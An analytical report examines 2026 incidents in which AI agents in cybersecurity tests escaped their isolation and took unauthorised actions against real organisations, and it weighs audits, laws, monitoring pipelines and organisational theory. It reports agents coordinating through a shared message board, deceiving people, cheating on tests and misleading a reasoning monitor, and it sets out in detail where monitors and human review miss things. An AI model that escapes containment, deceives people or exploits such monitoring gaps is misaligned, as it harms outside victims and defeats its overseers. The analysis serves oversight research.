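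METR deals with the money problem by refusing payment for risk assessments. Donors can make this possible. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It still accepts free access and computing credits from developers, and it cannot do the work without their cooperation. A company that disliked a report could decline to renew METR's access.

Goodfire has a different potential conflict. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money is good evidence of independence. But an assessor that a developer might buy has more to lose from a harsh report than one that is not for sale, and Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may be valuable without being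 much of an outside check.

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between a developer and an audit firm. Standard contracts would stop developers from shopping around for the easiest terms. According to the outline of OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company's protocols already have a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Anthropic requires that evaluators own no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

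Another safeguard would be a body that audits the auditors. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit company accounts and can punish bad work. An AI equivalent could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could also assign auditors to developers so that developers could not choose their own, though Brundage and colleagues do not make this one of their main recommendations. The body would still need inspectors who understand frontier AI, and most such people work for developers or for the evaluators it would inspect.

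### Can six people audit a frontier developer?

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, does not think outside evaluators can hold developers to account. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he said that six people with that access would spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents it brings. Anthropic had compared its programme to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Krell replied that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He still welcomed the programme as a pilot.

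An evaluator's chance of finding a serious problem depends on how many records she can read and who picks them. Suppose a developer has 1,000 incident records and three of them reveal such a problem. If she picks 100 at random to read, she has about a 73 percent chance of missing all three. If she picks 500, the chance falls to about 12 percent. If the company picks the records instead, reading more may not help at all.

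She can do better than chance if an employee tells her where to look, which is another reason access to staff matters. She can also use AI to read everything. METR did this after the July attack and caught its AI agents making mistakes, so the method saves time but its results need to be checked.

Brundage and colleagues suggest an accreditation scheme with specialist qualifications, and teams drawn from several organisations when no single one has all the necessary skills. They also want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, and funding for research on better auditing tools. None of this will produce many experienced auditors within a year. Until then, it makes sense to send the few available to the developers with the most dangerous models, and to have them examine incidents and internal use before tests that the company has already repeated many times.

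### What the law requires

A company that invites an outside evaluator in can also end the evaluator's access. Legislation can remove that choice, but current laws rely mainly on companies' reports about themselves.

| Measure | When | Who explains what to whom | What can follow a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. They send the state incident reports and summaries of the risk from internal use | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
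| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers publish their safety approach and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Developers of the most capable models assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office | Up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market |
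| White House Accord | Signed on 29 September 2026, voluntary | Six companies promised independent assessments of their safety controls | No legal penalty |

SB 53 makes safety frameworks partly enforceable. A large developer violates the law if it breaks its own published framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. California's attorney general could ask whether OpenAI halted development of Astra when its framework required it to. But the company can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. A developer with a strict framework also faces more legal risk than one that promised little, so its lawyers have a reason to recommend writing "may" rather than "will" in the framework.

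The American fines are small for companies this large. A developer that spends $1 billion a week on computing power spends $1 million about every ten minutes. A fine that size will not change a decision about a launch, although fines for multiple violations would add up. The lawsuit that comes with a fine might change the decision, because a court can order the company to hand over internal messages, and its customers can read about them.

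The European fines could be large enough to deter developers. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, a 3 percent fine would be $1.5 billion. The Commission can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with independent experts if necessary, so it does not have to accept what the company tells it. It has something close to stop authority, since it can take a model off the European market, but that power would have done little about the July tests, which took place inside OpenAI.

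SB 53 does not require an outside audit. A developer has to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it can describe very little. The EU's code of practice goes further and asks signatories to bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with exceptions such as when they can't find anyone qualified.

California's 2026 auditor registry is meant to address the supply of auditors. A public list can help developers and insurers find an auditor, but being listed does not prove skill or independence, and the list alone does not make companies hire from it. Developers may also have to answer to several states under different rules, given Illinois's SB 315 and the laws in California and New York. This is expensive for companies but has some value for the public, because an official in one state may ask a question that officials in another missed.

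Protecting employees who report dangers supports all these laws, because officials often cannot tell that a company's report is incomplete unless an insider tells them.

### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These promises are sensible, and it is useful that six rivals made the same ones, because none of them can complain that it alone bears the burden.

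The accord is weak because nobody can enforce it in court. If a company hires a friendly auditor and shows her very little, the government can criticise it in public or threaten to legislate. OpenAI has already cited the accord as one reason for its embedded assessments, though Mowshowitz noticed that it didn't mention Altman's pledge of 12 September when it did so. He thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord, which calls for independent assessments of safety controls but apparently doesn't require giving the assessor an employee's access.

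## Can oversight fail because nobody could see or understand enough?

Assessors with full access to a developer's records, like the company's own staff, still have to read them and work out what they mean. A developer could have clear rules, directors willing to enforce them and no deadline to meet, and its overseers might still miss a danger because the evidence was in one record among millions, or because nobody understood it. If that is mainly what went wrong in 2026, stricter rules and better incentives would have helped less than their supporters expect.

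### Handing research to AI agents

The amount of work to oversee is growing quickly because developers now give much of their research to AI agents. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves". By August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report for Apollo Research, examines how far developers have handed three functions to AI agents: doing the research, reviewing it, and deciding what happens next. It concludes that agents already do most of the execution, such as writing code, and most of the review. People still choose the main research directions and approve large training runs and releases.

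Their summary is more alarming than this evidence supports. The share of research that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, and they take this as a sign that safety assessments and release decisions are passing to agents. But "leads" means that an agent completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result.

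Human review is under pressure because it delays the rest of the work. If a project needs 80 hours of research and 20 hours of human review, and agents do the research ten times as fast, the project takes 28 hours, 20 of them for review. If agents also did the review ten times as fast, it would take 10 hours. The faster agents get, the larger the share of the remaining time a company can save by replacing the human reviewer. Human code review is already the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

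### How much does a person read?

Anthropic uses two automated monitors to oversee its agents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The first screens every action before the agent carries it out. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. The second reads transcripts afterwards to catch problems that develop more slowly. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, which pass about 50 of the most serious to people.

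Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues worked it out from the company's statement that the monitor flags one or two in every thousand. At those rates, 100,000 flags correspond to 100 million or 50 million transcripts, respectively.

| Stage | Transcripts per week | Share passed to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 50 to 100 million | 1 or 2 in 1,000 |
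| Flagged by the monitor | About 100,000 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| Read by people | About 50 | |

Safety reviewers read 50 transcripts out of 50 million to 100 million, which is between one in a million and one in two million.

These figures cover only the most-used platform, and they leave out engineers who see agents' work while supervising it or checking code. Each transcript may also cover only a small amount of work. If 30,000 agents ran round the clock and produced all of these transcripts, each agent would finish one every three to six minutes. An agent's plan could then be spread over hundreds of transcripts that look harmless individually.

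OpenAI's published figures imply that it sent between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of its internal coding sessions for human review. That is at least ten times Anthropic's share, but the companies count different things, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI's oversight is better.

### Why a small share can be enough

The share of transcripts people read matters much less than the chance that a dangerous transcript is among them. Suppose 20 out of 50 million transcripts show an agent doing something dangerous. If people read 5 million at random, which would be wildly impractical, they could expect to find two of the 20. If a good filter passed on 50 transcripts that included 18 of the 20, people could find all 18 by reading just those 50.

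The company's chance of catching a dangerous transcript depends on every stage of review. If the monitor flags 90 percent of dangerous transcripts, further checks pass 60 percent of those to readers, and the readers recognise 90 percent of what they receive, the company catches about 49 percent. Perfect readers would raise this only to 54 percent.

Outsiders have some evidence of how well the automated monitors work, but almost none for later stages such as human review. Apollo has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting misbehaviour in real agents' transcripts and counting what the monitors missed. Nobody has published a similar test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic concedes that it has not extensively tested its summaries or its human readers, and OpenAI has yet to set standards for how reliable its own reviewers should be, according to Pistillo and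 colleagues.

A company could check its filter by reading a sample of the flags it discards, but this is slow because dangerous cases are rare. If reviewers read 500 randomly chosen discarded flags and found no serious cases, up to 0.6 percent of all discarded flags could still be serious at the usual 95 percent confidence level, or about 600 a week.

Testers can avoid this problem by planting flaws, because they then know how many there are. American airport security does this by projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. But reviewers may be more alert when they suspect a test, and testers can only plant flaws they have thought of. An automated monitor may also share blind spots with the agents it watches, especially if it runs on a similar model.

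The filter also has to receive the records. At Anthropic, one internal setting turned off both the blocking and the logging of dangerous biological content, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company later ran a model over the affected conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Until then, a low count of flagged conversations would have been falsely reassuring.

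### When reading is not enough

A person can read the right record and still misjudge it. Agents usually submit code with their own explanation of what they did, and reviewers tend to accept it, according to Help Net Security's account of the study by Carlucci and colleagues. As agents add more code and tests to a company's systems, reviewers also come to judge what is normal by the agents' work. They may then fail to recognize a mistake that the agents make consistently.

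Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 percent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. They do not say how often people would have chosen it anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the agents influenced their choices. They also report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish commercial models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Hiring more reviewers would not solve that problem, because they would rely on the same tests.

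A failure can also start with an ordinary change that passes the usual checks. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputes Google DeepMind's argument that a model would need exceptional skill at hiding its actions to cause severe harm. One of the paper's counterexamples is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose checks let through a faulty software release in 2012 without anyone having to hide anything. The software sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

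### Perrow: accidents that nobody could foresee

The American sociologist Charles Perrow thought some systems were bound to have accidents however well people ran them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he started with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room indicated only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators thought the valve was shut and cut back the emergency cooling the reactor needed. Investigators blamed them for this, but Perrow argued that they could not have understood the situation from what they could see.

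Perrow thought that complexity and tight coupling together cause such accidents. A system is complex, in his sense, when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see or understand. It is tightly coupled when each step quickly sets off the next, leaving operators little room to intervene. In a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anybody can stop them. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they happen often.

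In Perrow's theory, overseeing a complex system requires people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while overseeing a tightly coupled one requires central control and responses decided in advance. He doubted that one organisation could do both well. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact.

The signs of trouble that OpenAI's staff saw in May 2026 fit the idea of complexity quite well. A shared login, a server that many tests could write to and a set of impossible tasks might each have looked tolerable, but together they let supposedly isolated agents cooperate. Tight coupling fits badly, because staff had about six weeks between the May sighting and the break-in at Hugging Face and could have stopped the tests without damaging anything. A reactor, by contrast, keeps producing heat after its operators shut it down. Coupling was much tighter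 by July, when hundreds of agents were acting faster than people could follow.

Perrow also distinguished these accidents from ordinary component failures, which he thought were far more common. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Perrow's supporters could answer that every accident looks preventable once somebody has listed its causes. That warning about hindsight is fair, but it does little to excuse what happened in May, because a team had already seen both the message board and the forbidden internet access.

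### Vaughan: how a warning sign becomes normal

Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, a danger people had seen for years. The shuttle broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, past rubber seals called O-rings. Many people concluded that NASA's managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the launch schedule.

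In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan explains that she began with a similar suspicion but abandoned it after reading the records. Engineers first found damage to an O-ring in 1981, although their design did not allow for any. They investigated, ran tests, calculated that a margin of safety remained and formally classified the damage as an acceptable risk. The shuttle flew safely. When worse damage appeared, they repeated the process and widened their idea of what was acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Actions that looked like rule-breaking to outsiders, such as issuing formal waivers, often followed NASA's own rules.

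The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's managers withdrew the recommendation. Vaughan thought the NASA managers were applying their usual standard, which required figures the engineers did not have. In her account, schedule pressure had shaped what everyone regarded as reasonable over many years, so nobody had to decide to trade safety for speed.

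Normalisation takes repetition, so a single sighting in May cannot show it. The sighting is closer to what Vaughan called a weak signal, one too ambiguous to seem alarming at the time. The decision of 27 June is a better candidate for normalisation, because staff had come across the behaviour again and judged that the run did not need to stop. But Vaughan could show normalisation at NASA because its engineers had written down why they accepted each risk, and OpenAI has published no such analysis from May or June. Her theory fits if staff studied the agents' behaviour and recorded why it was tolerable, but not if they just moved on to other work.

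Her concept of "structural secrecy" may fit the May incident better. She used the term for the way an organisation's divisions and layers keep people from knowing what their colleagues know, even when nobody is hiding anything. OpenAI's incident leaders did not know about a message board that other staff had seen.

The emails about monitoring are harder to reconcile with Vaughan's account, because executives who had been explicitly warned replied by citing the release timetable. That is closer to the deliberate trade she rejected in NASA's case, although the executives may have sincerely thought the gap was minor. Perrow later complained that she put too much weight on culture and too little on power.

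David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also puts culture first. When he resigned in the autumn of 2026, he wrote in an essay that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws" (quoted by thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). He also thinks developers are not nearly careful enough. An unhealthy culture may explain why staff overlook a danger, but executives strongly influence that culture.

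### Can a company choose not to know?

Companies decide how many agents to run and how many people to employ to check on them. If reading a transcript takes an hour, the 50 that Anthropic reads each week need little more than one full-time reader. A hundred readers could get through 4,000 a week, and reading all 100,000 flagged transcripts would take 2,500 people. So Anthropic could afford to read many times more than it does, but to have people read every flagged transcript, it would need thousands of readers, fewer agents or a more selective monitor.

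Some of what developers missed would have been easy to find. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, pointed out that the first of the company's 2026 break-ins happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic already had the evidence in its files and found it soon after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

A company that suspects nothing has little reason to pay for a search, so failing to look is not always cynical. That excuse is much weaker when someone who could close a gap knows about it and leaves it open. OpenAI's executives had heard about their monitoring gap before the break-in, but there is no comparable public evidence that anyone had warned Anthropic's leaders about theirs.

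No developer, however well funded, can yet reliably test whether a model is hiding its aims. But a developer that knows this still decides how fast to proceed. It can reasonably argue that waiting for complete understanding would end most research, and that some dangers only become visible once a system exists. This is a good reason to run a few agents under close supervision, but a weaker reason to run 30,000.

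### Monitoring more of the work

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of frontier agents, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company is also building controls to stop employees accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Both steps should help with agents that nobody was watching.

Wider coverage also produces more flags. If Anthropic monitored three times as many transcripts and flagged the same proportion, it would have 300,000 flags a week, and people would read one in 6,000 instead of one in 2,000. Wider coverage therefore needs better filtering or more readers.

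Reviewers also have to act in time. When an OpenAI model reached the internet in September, a person was looking at the alert within 18 minutes. But Pistillo and colleagues note that staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the run, while agents can do a great deal in minutes. Monitors that block an action immediately are faster, but they usually block one action at a time, and an agent can keep looking for a way round.

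### Keeping work within the limits of review

A company can also make work wait for review. Anthropic did this with some of its high-risk training environments, which it kept paused until people could check them. It could apply the same idea to everyday work by not launching new agents while the queue of serious flags is longer than staff can clear in, say, two days.

Such a limit would matter most in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 a week, people would need almost two years to read them. They would presumably work faster in a crisis, but the agents might keep producing new flags.

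A team can shorten the queue by making the monitor less sensitive, so someone who does not run the agents should control its settings. Stix and colleagues proposed in 2025 that each developer set up a team to monitor internal use and a board to supervise that team, and either could control the settings. The limit would also slow the company down, which is hard to accept while rivals keep going.

### Reporting near misses

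A near miss can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt. Pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and can usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional. OpenAI's public reports of misaligned behaviour serve a similar purpose. They began with six cases, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

The *Challenger* disaster shows the risk of relying on near-miss reports. NASA's engineers had reported and discussed the seal damage for years, and the discussions helped make it seem normal. A near-miss report would be more useful if its author had to state what further evidence would justify stopping. If the team that saw the message board in May had written that a second sighting should halt the tests, the staff on call on 27 June would have had a reason to halt them.

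### Publishing measures of delegation

Anthropic has proposed that developers publish how much agent activity they monitor, how long review takes and how often monitors flag something, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. These figures would help outsiders follow changes over time, but none measures how much reviewers miss.

Pistillo and colleagues want a US government centre to set a common standard that includes harder tests. Developers would report the share of planted flaws that get past both monitors and people, and how often people reject proposals that testers deliberately made bad. They would also list the decisions that only a person may make. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for certain decisions, but has not said which ones.

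Developers would also report delegation task by task, because an average doesn't show how delegated tasks are distributed across projects. A figure of 26 percent could mean that agents lead about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or every task in about a quarter of the projects. The second case is more worrying because one agent's mistake would go straight to another agent at the next stage.

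Apollo tests monitors professionally, so it would probably gain work from such a standard. The choice of measures still matters, because companies can easily game some of them. If Anthropic's staff read 5,000 trivial transcripts a week instead of 50 serious ones, the share read by people would rise a hundredfold, but oversight would get worse. The planted-flaw test is harder to game if someone outside the company chooses the flaws.

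## Did organisations with different rules and incentives fail in the same way?

OpenAI was one of five organisations whose hacking tests spilled into the real world in 2026, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before their release. These organisations differ in who owns them, what rules they follow and whether they sell anything, so comparing them can test some of the explanations. For example, if this kind of failure required commercial pressure, it should not have happened at an organisation that sells nothing.

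### The five cases

In each case, agents trying to complete a hacking exercise took unauthorised action against real outsiders. Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests the security of AI systems, was involved in three of the cases.

| Organisation | Who ran the test | Who noticed, and how soon | How the public found out | Cause the organisation gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Its own staff, about nine days after the Hugging Face break-in began. They had seen earlier signs in May and June | OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, five days after Hugging Face reported the attack | Agents got round the isolation by exploiting an unknown software flaw, and monitoring was incomplete |
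| Anthropic | Anthropic, in environments built by Irregular | Its own staff, searching old transcripts. Three incidents had gone unnoticed for up to three months, and a fourth for about seven | Its own announcements, in July and September | At first, a misunderstanding with Irregular that left the internet open. Later, also the models' bad judgement |
| Google | Irregular | Irregular told Google in late July about incidents in May | Google's confirmation of 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report | Unintended internet access, and a model that took real websites for part of the test |
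| Meta | Irregular | Irregular told Meta. News reports gave no date for the break-in | Meta's statement of 5 August, after a report by The Information | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| AISI | AISI | Its security team, within about three days | Its own announcement of 4 August | Internet access it had allowed on purpose, a risk judgement it had not updated, and no live monitoring |

### An organisation with nothing to sell

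AISI is part of a government department (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). It has no model to launch and no investors to please, but its test still went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two simulated networks over 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total, some of which involved deceiving real people. AISI found no resulting harm, partly because someone outside the institute spotted malicious code and refused to accept it.

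AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". This looks more like a problem of discretion than of incentives, because staff were free to accept the risk and apparently no rule required them to reconsider it when a much more capable model arrived.

AISI's staff also had a recent reason to reconsider. OpenAI announced its break-in on 21 July, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests two days later. AISI's agents misbehaved on the open internet between 25 and 28 July. The staff may not have seen the cases as similar, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed environment and AISI's had permission to go online.

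The people running AISI's test were under no pressure to sell a product, so that pressure cannot fully explain the incident there. It may still have contributed, because 17 of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic had trained while racing its competitors. Commercial pressure may also have mattered at OpenAI, whose executives had answered a warning about monitoring by citing the release timetable.

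### A different owner, a similar blind spot

Trustees who hold no shares appoint most of Anthropic's directors, and OpenAI has no such arrangement. Anthropic still took longer than OpenAI to notice that its models had broken into other organisations. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began searching 141,006 old test runs on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, involving six runs. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known that the models could reach the internet. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything either.

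Anthropic's first search missed a batch of transcripts, which its staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, over 3,000 times as many as before. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is fairly reassuring, although an Anthropic model was checking the work of other Anthropic models, and people who design a search around known incidents may miss unfamiliar ones.

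Ownership could hardly have helped with detection, because trustees cannot act on a break-in nobody has told them about. Anthropic concedes it could have found the problem sooner by checking every route to the internet before testing, or by watching the logs as the tests ran. AISI and OpenAI also lacked adequate live monitoring of their tests. One likely reason is that, as Anthropic observes, hacking exercises with invented targets "may appear to be low-risk" because nothing inside them is real.

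Live monitoring might not have been enough without the power to block an action, and some kinds of monitor would have failed. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the old transcripts, the ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the case that worried Anthropic most. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its targets were simulated, and this misled the monitor.

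### Three customers of one contractor

The incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta were not independent. An Irregular spokesperson called Meta's incident the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Irregular also confirmed that Google's incidents involved the same security issues, according to Sabin (2026) in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. In one Google test and one Anthropic test, the invented target even happened to share its name with a real company.

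A shared fault explains how the models at three companies got online, but not why none of the companies noticed on its own at the time. Sabin's source said the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that this left it unclear how each side expected the tests to run. Each side may have assumed the other was checking the internet connection. If so, hiring a better contractor would only partly fix this failure of accountability.

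The companies also described the shared fault differently. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic called the fault a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The causes in the table therefore partly reflect how each organisation chose to share out the blame.

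Some reports give Irregular a larger role. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* links the company to similar incidents at OpenAI, and The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) includes the Hugging Face break-in among them. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account, in which the agents escaped from a test on OpenAI's research network.

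After the first two announcements, the law firm Lowenstein cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Five organisations are better evidence, but if one contractor's fault accounts for three of them, there are only about three independent examples of a test boundary failing.

### Was OpenAI unusually bad?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, told The New York Times that "in some sense, this is an OpenAI-specific problem" (the article was carried by the Indian newspaper DT Next). He blamed very bad security and sloppy training practices, but added that other AI companies were not much better.

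Both the number and the severity of the incidents support his view. OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Anthropic had announced only four incidents, though a warning does not necessarily mean that agents broke in. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together in the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic found only agents acting alone, through a connection somebody had left open, and Google says its model stopped each time it identified a target as real.

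OpenAI's staff also saw warning signs and let the test continue, which nobody at the other companies is publicly known to have done. This is probably the best evidence of a fault particular to OpenAI. But OpenAI's monitoring at least produced an alert in June, whereas Anthropic's staff seem to have received no alert that they could have dismissed.

OpenAI presents the break-in as a sign of a wider problem. It called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and said it was sharing what it had learned because the wider community was entering "a new frontier of AI capability". Mills (2026) wrote more directly in *Scoop*, an Axios report, that the biggest developers face a similar challenge. But some people at OpenAI told her that the Hugging Face break-in was a one-off caused by an unusual test of an unreleased model. Both accounts could be right if most advanced models tend to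 break rules and OpenAI's test gave them an exceptional opportunity to do so.

When the same people test different companies' models, the results are more informative than either side's opinion. thezvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* cites AISI figures in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat on 12.6 percent of tests and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 7.8 percent. Every developer's models tried to cheat to some degree. The order was reversed in AISI's July incident, where Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 unauthorised actions in 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for two in 35.

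AISI researchers later re-created that incident in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that six of seven models from the two companies often went ahead with an attack in situations where they said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people. Mythos 5 gave bad justifications more often than any other model. The tendency is not confined to OpenAI's models, though these tests cover only how models behave, not how well each company contains them.

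Anthropic's own account moved in the same direction. In July, Anthropic distinguished its incidents from OpenAI's partly by calling them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. By September it had withdrawn that claim, after concluding that its models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google maintains its model was not acting against its training. Google may be right, but Anthropic first gave a similar explanation and withdrew it after looking more closely.

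### How quickly they noticed and told the public

AISI noticed within days, while Anthropic took months. AISI may have watched more carefully because it had no product, but the difference could also be due to scale and luck. AISI had only 122 runs to monitor, and its alert came from general security monitoring that happened to pick up unusual traffic. It might have missed a quieter agent. OpenAI was also lucky, because it detected its agents when they attacked its own systems.

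The organisations differed in how soon they told the public. OpenAI announced its involvement a day after recognising its agents, Anthropic six days after finding its first incidents, and AISI after a week. Google knew for about seven weeks and said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal reported the story, though it did make sure the three affected companies knew. The Irish Times reported that Google thought a public announcement unnecessary because its model had done no damage, and ETV Bharat reported that Google believed its safety checks had worked as intended. That view of the checks is generous, given that the model had reached the internet by mistake and Google learned of it about two months later.

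OpenAI's speed also deserves somewhat less credit. Fortune (2026) notes that Hugging Face had already described the attack publicly, so silence would have been risky. A former OpenAI safety employee alleges in DT Next's *The fix isn't hard* that the company failed to disclose another incident even when 31 members of Congress asked.

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with unusual ownership, disclosed their incidents themselves, while Google and Meta commented after journalists had found out about theirs. Four companies are far too few to show that ownership explains the difference. Anthropic and OpenAI also both rely heavily on a reputation for being careful, and might have suffered more if a cover-up had been exposed.

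In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, published in August, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) wrote that the public knew about these failures only because the companies had chosen to disclose them. Meta's case was already partly an exception, and Google's later case was a clearer one. Their broader point still holds, because no independent institution could have discovered the incidents.

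### Why a thorough search can make a developer look worse

Suppose a careful developer has had 10 serious incidents and searches well enough to find 9. A careless one has had 30 but searches so little that it finds 3. If both announce everything they find, the careful developer appears three times as dangerous, although it had a third as many incidents. Searching harder would also give journalists and regulators more to criticise, so the careless developer has little reason to do it.

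Anthropic took this risk when it kept looking for incidents after July, and the fourth incident made its record look worse. OpenAI may also look bad partly because it published so much. The former employee writing in DT Next complains that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed far less detail than OpenAI. That seems harsh on Anthropic, which published a long assessment and the transcript of its most worrying incident.

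Raw counts also mix grave events with minor ones. Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models did something problematic. Some came from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, and many were attempts that failed. Developers run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many episodes.

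Rates of misbehaviour are also hard to compare. Agents misbehaved in about 8 percent of AISI's runs, compared with about one in 23,500 of those in Anthropic's first search. This roughly 2,000-fold difference does not measure how careless each organisation was, because AISI gave agents internet access on purpose and counted failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, across a much wider range of tests.

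The table also includes only organisations that had a failure, so there are no successful ones to compare them with. A developer that has announced no failures might have better safeguards, or it might never have looked for failures.

METR may eventually be able to make a fairer comparison. It has already studied the OpenAI agents, Anthropic has promised it wide access for an initial eight weeks, and AISI is sharing its transcripts. METR would still need to search each organisation's records in the same way, using the same definition of an incident. It would also need to ask each organisation what its staff knew at the time, which METR did not try to establish at OpenAI.

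## How can a failure with several causes be explained, and which remedy follows?

The comparison of five organisations shows that a hacking test can go wrong even at an organisation that sells nothing. It cannot show how much commercial pressure mattered at OpenAI, where several other things went wrong at the same time. Explanations of the Hugging Face break-in often name only one cause, such as a culture of haste or a badly built sandbox, and so suggest only one remedy. But removing one cause may prevent the next failure or change nothing, depending on how the causes interact.

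### How causes combine

Some failures happen only when all of their causes are present. If an agent can steal data only when it has both a route to the internet and a working password, the company can prevent the theft by either closing the route or cancelling the password, whichever is cheaper.

In other cases each cause is enough by itself. Suppose the alarm on a test is off and nobody is on duty to hear it. Either fault would let an agent escape unnoticed, so turning the alarm back on doesn't help unless the company also puts someone on duty.

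Causes can also strengthen one another. A vague rule may do little harm when a careful reviewer has a month to apply it, and so may a tight deadline when the rule is clear, but the two together are more dangerous than either seems alone.

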